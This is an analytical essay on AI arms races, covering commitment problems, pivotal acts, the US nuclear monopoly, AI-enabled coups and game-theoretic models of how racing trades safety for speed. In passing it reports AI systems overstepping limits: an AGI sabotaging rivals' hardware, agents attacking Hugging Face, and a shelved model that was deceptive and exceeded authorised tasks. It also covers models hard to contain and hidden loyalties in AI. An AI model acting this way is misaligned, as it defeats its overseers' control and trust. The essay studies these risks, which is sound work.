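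If the front-runner fights now, it can expect 0.8 × 10 − 2, or 6 units. If it waits, the most its rival can concede this year is everything, which is worth 1. From next year the rival will concede only enough to stop the front-runner from fighting. That is 0.5 × 10 − 2, or 3 units, which are worth 2.7 today. Waiting brings 3.7 at best, so the front-runner fights. The rival would gladly promise more, but it would have no reason to keep the promise after catching up. Fearon's general condition for an attack is

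δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning a war before and after the shift, c is the declining state's cost of war, and δ is the weight each state gives to the next period relative to this one. In the example, the left side is 0.25 and the right side is 0.02.

The front-runner can be tempted to fight even if war would do it great harm. If war did it 6 units of damage, out of the 10 at stake, it would still expect to end up with 2 units by fighting and only 1 by waiting. Nuclear retaliation could easily do more than 10 units of damage, so it matters a great deal whether a decisive advantage is possible at all. Powell (2006) found that all the commitment problems Fearon described share this mechanism, in which power shifts so far and so fast that no concession today can make up for it. An intelligence explosion would be an extreme case of such a shift.

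Repeated play can make cooperation possible even in a prisoner's dilemma, but not if one betrayal would remove the victim for good. Fearon compares states in that position to two gunslingers in a town without a sheriff. Both would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back, so neither can believe the other's promise not to.

The winner also has a commitment problem, since it cannot prove to weaker states that it will leave them alone. Bostrom gives an example from the Reykjavík summit of 1986, where Ronald Reagan offered to share American missile defences with the Soviet Union once they worked. Reagan may well have meant it, but Mikhail Gorbachev thought the offer was a ruse, because the Americans at the time would not even share their technology for milking cows. If the leader in an AI race sincerely offered to share superintelligence,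 its rivals would probably not believe it either, and they might try to stop it before it won.

A winner might also act out of conviction. Many advocates of racing assume what Mateusz calls the "beneficial US hegemony thesis", which holds that it would be good if the United States gained a decisive strategic advantage. A government that believes this has a reason to use the advantage even if nobody threatens it. Chinese leaders have convictions too, but they don't necessarily want to rule the world. Mateusz cites the political scientist David Kang, who argues that China has historically sought regional dominance without conquest. If Kang is right, a victorious China would be more likely to force a settlement over Taiwan than to try to govern Americans. Americans might still find that intolerable, but it would be far from the outcome in the bottom row of the table.

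### Pivotal acts

Some people who fear loss of control want the winner to act. They hope that the first group to build a safe AGI will carry out a "pivotal act", a single deed large enough to put humanity on a safer path. The usual proposal is to shut down every other AGI project. The AI researcher Andrew Critch says he heard the case for this from dozens of people, and sets it out in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022):

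1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its developers align it very carefully.
2. If the first group to build a safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe one.
3. Therefore, the first group should use its AGI to destroy the others' hardware.

The AGI might hack into competitors' computers and erase their data, or send out tiny robots to find and wreck AI chips without hurting anyone. It might also run media campaigns to get competitors shut down by legal means, or demonstrate what it could do and threaten to do it. In a half-joking version, the winner would "melt all the chip fabs", the factories that make the chips.

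Critch accepts the argument's first two steps but denies that the conclusion follows. Before a company reaches AGI, it will probably develop other abilities that surprise people. It can show these to influential outsiders who had not believed in the danger, and those outsiders can help bring in regulation. The cryptographic discoveries of 2026 are a modest example, since agencies on both sides of the Atlantic responded to them without anyone having to attack a rival.

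Critch also thinks that merely planning a pivotal act does harm. Employees change jobs and talk, so competitors will learn that a company intends to invade their property. They will fear for their safety and feel they must win no matter what, so they will take more risks. Within the company, people who have prepared for years to use a powerful technology will feel pressure to use it before anyone can stop them. The pivotal act would also depend on an AGI that might be deceiving its makers.

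One reader answered Critch that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." On this view, people who favour pivotal acts have considered governments and international bodies but don't expect them to act in time. *Pivotal acts means something specific* also defends pivotal acts, arguing that people can't use sayings like "heroism never makes a big difference" to tell whether they are in the exceptional case where it does. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch instead proposes reaching the same goal through many smaller acts by many people and institutions. He admits that this takes more coordination, but he thinks it could avoid the extreme risks of a single act.

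Critch's objection is aimed at companies and applies less clearly to governments. He wants humanity to develop ways of destroying AI hardware in an emergency, such as an irresponsible nation developing AGI unsafely. If the United States destroyed hardware for that reason, China would have trouble telling whether it was responding to an emergency or using its AI to stay on top. Each government could also believe it was the responsible one. Amodei writes that Chinese projects would run alignment risks that American companies are carefully preventing. A Chinese official could make the same accusation against American companies, citing the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

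The third premise is therefore more plausible if the winner's aim is a pivotal act rather than conquest. A winner that didn't want to rule anyone could still feel obliged to sabotage every other project, and the more seriously it took the danger of AI, the more obliged it would feel.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The period from August 1945 to August 1949 is the nearest thing to a historical test. According to the historian Michael Gordin (2010), it is the only time when just one nation could explode nuclear bombs. The United States had a hostile rival that it expected to catch up, and several well-known people urged it to strike first.

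The American nuclear monopoly was much less powerful than it sounds. *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a chapter of Paul Avey's *Tempting Fate* (2019), puts the American stockpile at 2 warheads in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. Planners thought it would take about 400 bombs to defeat the Soviet Union, according to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002). A witness thought President Truman "looked grim and gray" when he learned in 1947 how few bombs there were.

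The bombs were also hard to use. Until mid-1948 only 30 to 35 American bombers could carry them, and these had to fly from bases abroad to reach Soviet targets. A crew of 39 needed nearly two days to assemble one bomb. When General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command in late 1948, he ordered a practice attack, and no crew hit its target. Half of the 303 runs missed by more than 10,100 feet (nearly two miles), too far for a Hiroshima-type bomb to be effective.

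The Soviet Union had about 175 divisions, and the United States had the equivalent of two in Germany. American officials thought the Red Army could overrun continental Europe in about six months, and some thought it could do so in two. Under their war plans, American forces would retreat from most of the continent, bomb Soviet industry for a long time, and then mobilise an army to return.

*Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) shows that some Americans still wanted a preventive war. Admiral Ralph Ofstie advocated one in a classified memo. General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, taught that destroying an enemy's air power before it could attack was defence. According to Bostrom, Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann also favoured launching or threatening a first strike.

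In 1947 a board that had evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini recommended that the United States prepare to strike before an enemy could do it serious damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that the president should consider such a change of policy. They sent him the report with brackets around the relevant paragraphs so that he would not miss them, and noted that the decision was political and therefore his.

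Truman did not adopt the policy, and wrote in his memoirs that "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile writes that preventive war never became official policy partly because Americans held to the ideal that their country does not attack first. The other reason he gives is that nobody could say exactly what would justify an attack, such as whether it was enough that Soviet leaders predicted the defeat of capitalism or that they had built a bomb. In 1950, after the monopoly had ended, the Air Force removed Anderson from his post when he recommended preventive war to an interviewer, and Navy Secretary Francis Matthews called for willingness to pay "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace".

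A preventive war might well have failed, so scruples were not the only obstacle. The Harmon Report of 1949 estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry but might only increase the people's will to fight. A commenter on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), discussion notes on Bostrom's book, adds that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing a large part of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942.

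The United States did use its nuclear monopoly in milder ways. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, it offered to hand its nuclear technology to an international agency if the great powers gave up their United Nations vetoes on nuclear matters. Stalin refused because the Soviet Union would have been outnumbered in every vote. The bomb probably also made Stalin more careful. He withdrew his troops from Iran in 1946, dropped his demands on Turkey, and ended the Berlin blockade in 1949 after the Western airlift defeated it. Avey attributes this caution partly to fear of American nuclear weapons, though he found little direct evidence that Soviet leaders discussed an American nuclear response when they planned the blockade.

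Stalin also had a large advantage, so his conduct is a second test, though one that people rarely mention. He could have taken most of Western Europe in months and did not try, but he was afraid of the American bomb. In Eastern Europe, where nobody could stop him, he installed governments that answered to Moscow. That is a worrying precedent for what an authoritarian state might do with a decisive advantage, although his armies were already in those countries when the war ended.

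The American nuclear monopoly shows that a democracy can decline to attack a rival that is about to catch up, even when senior officers recommend it. It is weak evidence about how the winner of an AI race would use a decisive strategic advantage, because the United States never had such an advantage. Truman rejected a long and terrible war that he might have lost, so we can't infer that he would also have rejected a quick and bloodless one. Mateusz adds that the United States did not strike North Korea when it was about to become a nuclear power in the early 2000s. But that attack would also have been dangerous, because North Korean artillery could have devastated Seoul.

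### What restrains people, and what AI would change

Bostrom lists several reasons why people who could take over the world might not. They get less and less out of additional power and wealth, so few people would bet all they own on a fifty-fifty chance of doubling it, and no sane government would risk all its territory for a 10 percent chance of growing tenfold. People also follow rules that forbid certain acts whatever the benefits, or settle for an outcome that is good enough. And they know that revolutions often turn out differently from what the revolutionaries promised, so they hesitate to do something drastic and irreversible.

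Members of a conspiracy also have to worry about each other. If 60 people in a group of 100 seize power from the other 40, then 35 of the 60 could do the same to the remaining 25, and 20 of the 35 to the last 15. Each of the original 100 therefore has reason to defend the existing rules. Finally, conquest brings heavy losses. Another world war in the 1940s would have meant an almost unthinkable loss of lives, money and moral standing.

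A superintelligent AI that acts for itself might have none of these restraints. If a government controlled an obedient AI, some restraints would weaken more than others. The rulers would still have human appetites and, with luck, human scruples. But they could get better forecasts of the consequences of acting, so uncertainty would hold them back less. They would also need fewer helpers, so they would have fewer conspirators to fear and fewer officers who might refuse.

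The largest change would be that disarming rivals could do much less harm. Bostrom imagines a country so far ahead that it could disarm all others at the press of a button, without killing anyone or damaging anything. Such a country would be much more tempted to use its advantage than Truman was. With a still greater lead, it might persuade most of the world's people to lay down their arms. Bostrom concludes that a power with superintelligence and a large enough advantage would be more likely than past powers to form a "singleton", his term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. A singleton could be an empire or a democratic world government.

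That argument is sound if pressing the button would prevent nuclear retaliation. If the winner had to expect even a few nuclear explosions on its own cities, it would face a choice like Truman's, but against a rival that could retaliate.

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 shows how a state uses AI when its advantage is far from decisive. Palantir's Maven system, which uses AI to help select targets, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

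The cause of that strike is in dispute. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but by 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, September 2026, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Amodei told an interviewer in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, June 2026, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*).

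These reports show that a government already at war will use the AI it has, at a pace that leaves people little time to hesitate, and hesitation was one of the restraints Bostrom listed. Nothing in them suggests that Washington went to war because it had better AI.

### The case for a benign winner

Some winners would be much better than others. After 1945 the United States occupied Japan and western Germany and could have done nearly anything it liked there, but within about a decade both were self-governing and growing rich. In the Baruch Plan, the United States also offered to give up its nuclear monopoly, which Truman's critics wanted him to exploit. Katzke and Futerman, who oppose racing, agree that a world dominated by the United States would be preferable to one dominated by China or Russia, as long as the United States stayed liberal and democratic.

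A benign winner might not have to disable anyone. In the comments on Critch's essay, one reader suggested that the leading project could protect people directly, for instance with vaccines against engineered viruses. It could also deter attackers by threatening to shut down any AI that tried to do harm, and help other countries settle their disputes. Because it would lead in research and business, its influence might grow faster than anyone else's by peaceful means. The reader conceded that it would be a large difficulty if a project that spends time on safety lost its lead to one that doesn't, as may happen.

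Bostrom is not sure there would be a convincing moral objection if a winner used its advantage to replace arms races with a fair and representative world government, and did so by persuasion. Few governments would probably give up a lead on those terms, though the United States proposed something like it in 1946.

For a citizen of the winning state, this is a real argument for wanting to win. It is less reassuring to other countries, whose governments have to consider who might lead the winning state ten years later. A benign winner also has to remain benign towards its own people, which may be harder than remaining benign towards other countries.

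### Rivals at home

A faction that wanted to seize power at home would need much less than a decisive strategic advantage, because it would not have to find foreign submarines or intercept missiles. The need for cooperation usually stops such a faction, since soldiers have to follow its orders, officials have to keep the state running, and enough other people have to comply.

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this obstacle by doing the work of the people who might refuse. It describes three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI that is openly loyal to him personally. Someone could build hidden loyalties into AI that the army and government then adopt. Or a few people at a company or in a government could have sole access to AI abilities, such as planning and hacking, that nobody else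 can match.

An international race makes the third of these more likely. Katzke and Futerman point out that if superintelligence would give a state a decisive advantage over its rivals, it would give the few people who control it the same advantage over their fellow citizens. Control might rest with one company, one project leader or one part of the national security establishment. A state in a race has to work quickly and in secret, which leaves courts, legislatures and the public little chance to set limits. Katzke and Futerman think an AI would have to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, but a government rushing to get an obedient weapon has little reason to insist on that.

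A coup could also lead to loss of control over the AI. As a commenter on *AI-enabled coups* observes, people who seize power with AI have to trust it with a great deal and can't easily use other people to keep it in check. If the AI had goals of its own, the plotters would already have removed most of the checks on it.

Domestic rivals are in some ways the most likely targets of a winner's AI. Coups have been common in modern history, while no state has ever disarmed a nuclear power by force. This affects the case for racing, because the people who ran the winning project could use its AI to take power in their own country.

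### How strong the premise has to be

Whether racing is worthwhile depends on how bad a rival's victory would be, compared with winning and with catastrophe. Suppose winning is worth 1, a catastrophe such as losing control of AI is worth 0, and a rival's victory is worth v, a value between 0 and 1.

The following numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose that a state that does not race faces a 5 percent risk of catastrophe and that, if none occurs, it has a 30 percent chance of winning. Racing raises its chance of winning to 50 percent but raises the risk of catastrophe to 20 percent. If nobody else can win except its rival, the two policies are worth

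Not racing: 0.95 × (0.3 + 0.7v) = 0.285 + 0.665v

Racing: 0.80 × (0.5 + 0.5v) = 0.4 + 0.4v

Racing is better only if 0.115 is greater than 0.265v, so v must be below about 0.43. This means the rival's victory must be closer in value to catastrophe than to one's own victory.

The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. The last column of the next table covers the case where a side's own victory is worth only 0.7, because a domestic faction might end up in control.

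| Risk of catastrophe if the state races | Racing pays if v is below (own victory worth 1) | Racing pays if v is below (own victory worth 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| 20% | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| 30% | 0.21 | 0.14 |

Racing would not be worthwhile if it raised the risk of catastrophe above 43 percent, even if a rival's victory were as bad as catastrophe.

Katzke and Futerman use a similar example to explain why a government might race anyway. In their example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build it instead. A government that considers a Chinese victory as bad as human extinction (v = 0) will go ahead, since that halves the chance of the worst outcome. If China were sure to keep control of its AI and v were above 0.5, holding back would carry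 the smaller expected loss, and the government should wait.

The value of v depends on what the rival would do after winning. Suppose a rival's victory would be worth 0.8 if the rival left others mostly alone and 0.1 if it disarmed and ruled them. With the original figures, racing is worthwhile only if the chance of the harsh outcome is above about 52 percent. Now suppose the worst the rival would do is dictate terms of trade and keep the best AI for itself, and that this outcome is worth 0.6. Racing is then not worthwhile even if the rival is certain to do this.

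## How racing trades safety for speed

A state deciding whether to race needs to know how much racing would add to the risk of catastrophe. That depends on the technology, but also in large part on which precautions the racers skip. Each racer's choice of precautions depends on what it expects the others to do.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, is the best-known model of this problem. In it, several teams, which could be companies or states, compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, and if the AI doesn't, there is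 a disaster.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

### How the gap between two teams sets the risk

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and one leads by a gap D. The trailing team can overtake only by choosing a safety level more than D below the leader's.

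If D = 0.2, e = 0.5 and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the laggard can win by choosing a level just below 0.4, which gives it an expected value of almost 0.4. Letting the leader win is worth only 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3, so the laggard overtakes. If the leader drops to 0.4, the laggard has to go below 0.2 to win. Letting the leader win is then worth 0.2, so the laggard no longer gains by lowering its safety level to overtake.

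In general, conceding to a leader with safety level s is worth (1 − e)s, and overtaking is worth at most s − D. The laggard concedes if

(1 − e)s ≥ s − D, which means s ≤ D/e.

The leader chooses the highest level of safety it can have without losing, which is D/e, capped at 1. This matches the formula that Armstrong and colleagues give for the top team. The table shows the resulting risk of disaster.

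| Enmity | Gap of 0.1 | Gap of 0.2 | Gap of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| **0.5** | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| **0.25** | 60% | 20% | 0% |

The more capable team wins in every case, so racing makes the AI more dangerous without changing who builds it. With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, full precautions on both sides would be worth 1 to the leader and 0.5 to the laggard, while racing leaves them with 0.4 and 0.2. But full precautions would not last, because the laggard could do better by cutting its safety to just under 0.8 and winning. The leader would respond by cutting its own safety, and the two would keep undercutting each other.

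Enmity is the loss from a rival's victory relative to the loss from a disaster, so it falls if the disaster gets worse. Two governments that detest each other could have low enmity if both expected a failed AI to kill everyone. Their enmity would be high if they expected a failure to be a bad accident and a defeat to be permanent.

### More teams and more information

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous because the top two are then likely to be closer together, so merging teams usually makes it safer. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a newer model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues with a similar result, in which splitting an industry into more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

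The effect of information is more surprising. Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations: no team knows anyone's capability, even its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows everyone's. They draw each team's capability at random from a range between 0 and μ. A large μ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners. Their formulas give these average risks of disaster:

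| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | Five teams, e = 1, μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| **Their own capability** | 33% | 56% | 67% |
| **Everyone's capability** | 42% | 42% | 67% |

The race is safest when teams don't know whether they are ahead, because they then have less reason to take risks. Teams were mostly in that position in 2013, since they knew what staff and computers they had but not how hard AI would be to build. This is much less true of companies now, because they can compare their models on public tests every week.

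When each team knows only its own strength, weak teams take risks and strong ones are careful, so a reckless team can win only if every team is weak. If teams also know each other's strength, even two very strong teams will cut corners on safety when they are closely matched, so full information is the most dangerous case in the first column. In the second column, where enmity is lower and skill matters less, the order of the last two rows reverses.

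Adding teams generally raises the risk, but it can lower it when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. With more teams, it is more likely that at least one is strong enough to win carefully. With e = 1 and μ = 10, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 1.3 percent to 0.5 percent.

### When luck can decide the race

In the original model the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Real research is less predictable. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, therefore let the lower-scoring state win sometimes. They call a race "decisive" if a small lead in performance gives a large chance of victory. In their formula, a state that leads by k wins with probability

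1 / (1 + exp(−mk)),

where m is the decisiveness. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 percent chance of winning if m is 1, and an 88 percent chance if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches D/e again, so the older model is the extreme case.

Less decisive races are usually safer, because a state gains little by skipping precautions. Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. In the main example, which has an enmity of 0.9, it is safer for states to know each other's capabilities when decisiveness (m) is below about 6, and safer for them not to know when it is higher. When m is about 6, a lead of 0.2 gives a 77 percent chance of winning. The argument for racing has as its first premise that a short lead could be worth everything, which makes enmity high. If small leads also reliably decide who finishes first, publishing exact scores could do harm.

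Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with Cold War cases. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". American intelligence could not check the claim, the Air Force believed its rival was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information might have prevented that build-up. In the case of Sputnik, information intensified the race. The launch showed everyone that the two space programmes were close, and President Eisenhower then gave new priority to a satellite project he had been content to let proceed slowly.

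These cases show that beliefs about a rival change how hard a state competes. They are weaker evidence about safety, because a state can build more missiles without skipping tests. The atomic bomb is a closer parallel. Edward Teller, one of its designers, feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and urged a delay for more calculations. His colleagues found this very unlikely but stayed uneasy until the first test. They went ahead partly because they feared that Germany was close to building a bomb, which turned out to be wrong. They still checked the risk, but the race affected how much remaining doubt they would accept.

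### When a bigger lead backfires

In the original model, a larger gap between the leader and the laggard always makes the race safer. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) finds that the effect depends on how hostile and how capable the laggard is. States in its model can deploy a technology now or wait until they understand it better. A laggard that is only moderately hostile, or too weak to have much chance of winning, waits unless it catches up, so a large gap is safer. A very hostile laggard that is not too far behind would rather deploy a version it doesn't fully understand than wait, and in that case closing the gap lowers the shared risk.

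American export controls aim to widen the gap with China in AI. A wider gap should discourage China from racing if it doesn't think coming second would be a disaster. But if the United States persuades China that the winner will dominate the world, the same gap could encourage it to deploy AI it hasn't tested properly, so combining export controls with talk of total victory is worse than doing either alone.

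Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can backfire. In an invented example, the most powerful version of a military AI has a 40 percent chance of causing a disaster, so both states use a weaker version with a 5 percent chance. Researchers then reduce the powerful version's risk to 20 percent. If that is low enough to tempt the states to use it, the risk they face rises from 5 percent to 20. If the researchers had reduced it to 2 percent, everyone would have been safer. This supports finishing safety work, and perhaps sometimes holding back partial results, but not abandoning the work. States that already use the most dangerous version can only benefit from making it safer.

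### Races in which each side can watch the other

In the original model, teams choose only once, whereas real developers can speed up, slow down and respond to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at its own steady pace. The risk of disaster depends on how far the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research. A firm is "pacing" when it goes no faster than safety research.

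Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed. Suppose also that disaster strikes at a constant rate (the hazard) once AI gets ahead of safety. The results then fall into three ranges.

| Hazard | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| From 0.5 to 1 | Either racing or pacing |
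| Above 1 | Pacing, but not permanent racing |

The firms race when the danger is real but modest, and restrain themselves when it is severe. This restraint doesn't require goodwill, because each firm only wants to keep making money. When the danger is between these levels, both firms do better if both slow down, but a firm that slows down alone against a determined racer just loses its lead.

If safety research moved at 90 percent of top speed, the boundaries would fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Firms would then lose little growth by pacing, so they would accept it at much lower levels of danger. This is compatible with the finding that safety research can backfire, because that finding comes from a model of a different kind of progress. In that model, the technology itself becomes less dangerous, which makes firms more tempted to race.

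Information also plays a different part here. The older model focuses on learning how strong a rival is, which can reveal that the race is close, while Fudenberg and Koh focus on seeing what a rival does. If a firm can hide its best AI model for some time, it can build a lead before anyone reacts, which makes pacing harder to sustain. Together, the two results suggest that rivals gain more from evidence that the other side has slowed down than from a detailed account of its abilities, though in practice it may be hard to get one without the other.

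*Racing to Ruin* (2026), an economics paper, models firms that can stop racing only once and permanently. Both firms may continue until disaster is certain if a firm learns too slowly that its rival has stopped, or if each thinks the other is too likely to be a firm that never stops. When trust is moderate, faster detection can make things worse, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop first. With still faster detection, the disadvantage of stopping first becomes small enough for it to work.

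Both papers are about firms, though Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. For that to be true, the two governments would have to roughly agree on the danger. If one thinks the hazard is 0.2 and the other thinks it is 2, the first will race even if it can clearly see the second slowing down.

### Where the assumptions are weak

The original model ends when somebody builds the first AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that catastrophic risks could arise at many stages, including long after AGI exists. If each of ten successive generations of AI carried a 5 percent risk, the total risk would be about 40 percent, even though no single step looked reckless. A contest without one final prize should also put less pressure on competitors at each step. The model therefore fits the argument's first premise well, but exaggerates the pressure if that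 premise is wrong.

Safety work can improve a product as well as slow its development, because customers and generals both want AI that does what they ask. Suppose each unit of safety reduces speed by half a unit instead of a full unit. The leader can then maintain a safety level of D/(0.5e), where D is the gap and e is enmity, which is twice as high as before. With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the risk falls from 80 to 60 percent. However, reliability in ordinary use is different from safety against rare disasters, which is easier to skip. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a model of two countries choosing between a race and a moratorium, assumes that racing lowers safety from 1 to 0.85 at most. The size of this drop greatly affects the risk, but nobody has measured whether it is 15 points or 80.

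Advocates of racing sometimes argue that slowing down would also slow safety research, because researchers need advanced models to study. This is partly true, but a developer could study each stronger model for longer before building the next, and a close race discourages that.

As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes, the original model gives every team a payoff of zero after a disaster. This assumption fits an AI that escapes all human control, but not a faulty weapon that kills its own side's troops or a scandal that bankrupts one company. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) instead uses a race game in which a failure wipes out only the leading company.

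A leader is more careful if its failure would let the laggard take the prize safely. Conceding to a leader with safety level s is then worth 1 − es to the laggard, while overtaking is still worth at most s − D. The leader can therefore keep a safety level of (1 + D)/(1 + e) without making it worthwhile for the laggard to overtake. With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 1, that level is 0.6 instead of 0.2, so the risk is 40 percent instead of 80.

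*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the threat of a disaster that would harm everyone need not make racers more cautious, although many people expect it to. Its argument is that a loss all players share cancels out when each decides whether to move first. If a rival is about to launch an AI with a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, and a racer's own AI is equally dangerous, waiting saves nobody. The same holds if the disaster would kill thousands rather than billions.

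This reasoning holds only if one competitor's restraint does not change the total risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that slows down can lead its rival to slow down too, so firms race less when the danger is greater. Much of the disagreement about racing is about which of these situations governments think they are in.

### When the fastest runner also loses

Katja Grace, who has surveyed hundreds of AI researchers about the risks, doubts that AI development is like an arms race. In Time's *AI Is Not an Arms Race* (2023), she argues that one side in an ordinary arms race could in theory get ahead and win, but that the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself, so the side that rushes may lose along with everyone else.

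She compares the situation to a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully. But one person thinks Bob might sprint, and reasons that it would be better to sprint first himself because he would be more careful. His sprint may not replace Bob's, however. If Bob has a 20 percent chance of breaking the ice and the careful sprinter has a 10 percent chance, the chance that the ice breaks is 28 percent if both run. The careful sprinter reduces the danger only if he keeps Bob from running.

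In *Racing to the Precipice*, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, so a more careful winner makes one less likely. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety affect the risk as well. The more it does, the more dangerous the race becomes, because each state benefits less from its own precautions. When American companies say they must lead because they are more careful, they assume that their lead will stop others from building dangerous AI, rather than just add another project.

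Grace's point is compatible with the older model, which already includes the possibility that the winner destroys itself. With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader has only a 20 percent chance of enjoying its victory, yet it has no better choice. Grace shows that this trap depends on how much safety a slower pace adds, how bad it is to come second, and how others respond. If the gap exceeds the enmity, the leader can take every precaution and still win, so rushing would be foolish even for a selfish state.

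*AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) uses an analogy to answer people who say that companies are obviously racing. Several cities are each dragging a wooden horse through their own gates, determined to do it before their enemies do. Nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or enemy soldiers. A city does not have sufficient reason to want the biggest horse in its own square just because the other cities are hurrying.

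### What companies did in 2026

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon all came out between 9 and 18 November 2026. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranked the three companies' models first, second and third, and counted Neon as Google's fourth model in seven weeks. This looks like a close race, but fast releases don't prove that anyone skipped precautions, since a small improvement may need less testing than a large one.

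OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised.

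With rivals this close, a model with enmity near 1 would predict almost no safety. The shelving therefore suggests that enmity between companies is much lower, or that safety slows them less than the model assumes. Both are plausible, since a company that comes second loses customers but survives, and few customers want an agent that exceeds its instructions. Chief executives' stated preferences also suggest lower enmity. According to *Racing to Ruin*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked in January whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too, and he answered "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said that such a deal would be very hard to enforce.

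Still, the decision is limited evidence, because OpenAI had a successor on sale within about two months of the report and lost little of its competitive position. The evidence would be much stronger if a company kept its best model off the market for a year while rivals overtook it.

Withholding a release also doesn't stop development. In November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. According to Axios, these models were far more powerful than the companies' public ones and had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not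 make it safe, and later delayed a training run.

These accounts come from worried insiders and don't measure the risk. But they describe companies hiding their real progress from each other, which is the condition under which Fudenberg and Koh expect pacing to be hardest. Fudenberg and Koh may even understate the problem, because in that part of their model a hidden AI poses no risk until its owner deploys it.

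Some of this evidence also applies to states. A government project would use similar methods and probably many of the same engineers, so if companies have trouble containing their strongest models, a government should expect the same trouble. The evidence about incentives applies much less well. A state that fears subjugation has far higher enmity than a company that fears poor earnings, and it has no customers to complain about an unreliable product. One advantage might be that a state could wait without running out of money. But a secret military project has no public release to cancel, so its rivals might never learn that it had failed a safety test, or that it had continued anyway.

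## Attacking or sabotaging a rival before it wins

A state that is losing the race can speed up, or it can try to stop the front-runner before it wins, by damaging its computers, cutting off its chip supply or going to war. Its leaders have a reason to do so if they believe that the winner will use its AI against them.

An attack of this kind is preventive because it aims to stop a rival from growing stronger later, whereas a pre-emptive attack aims to forestall an enemy who is about to strike. The usual example of pre-emption is Israel's raid on Egypt's airfields in June 1967, when Egyptian troops had massed near Israel's border, though historians still argue about whether Egypt would have attacked. The distinction matters legally because many governments accept a right to strike first against an imminent attack, but few accept one against a distant danger.

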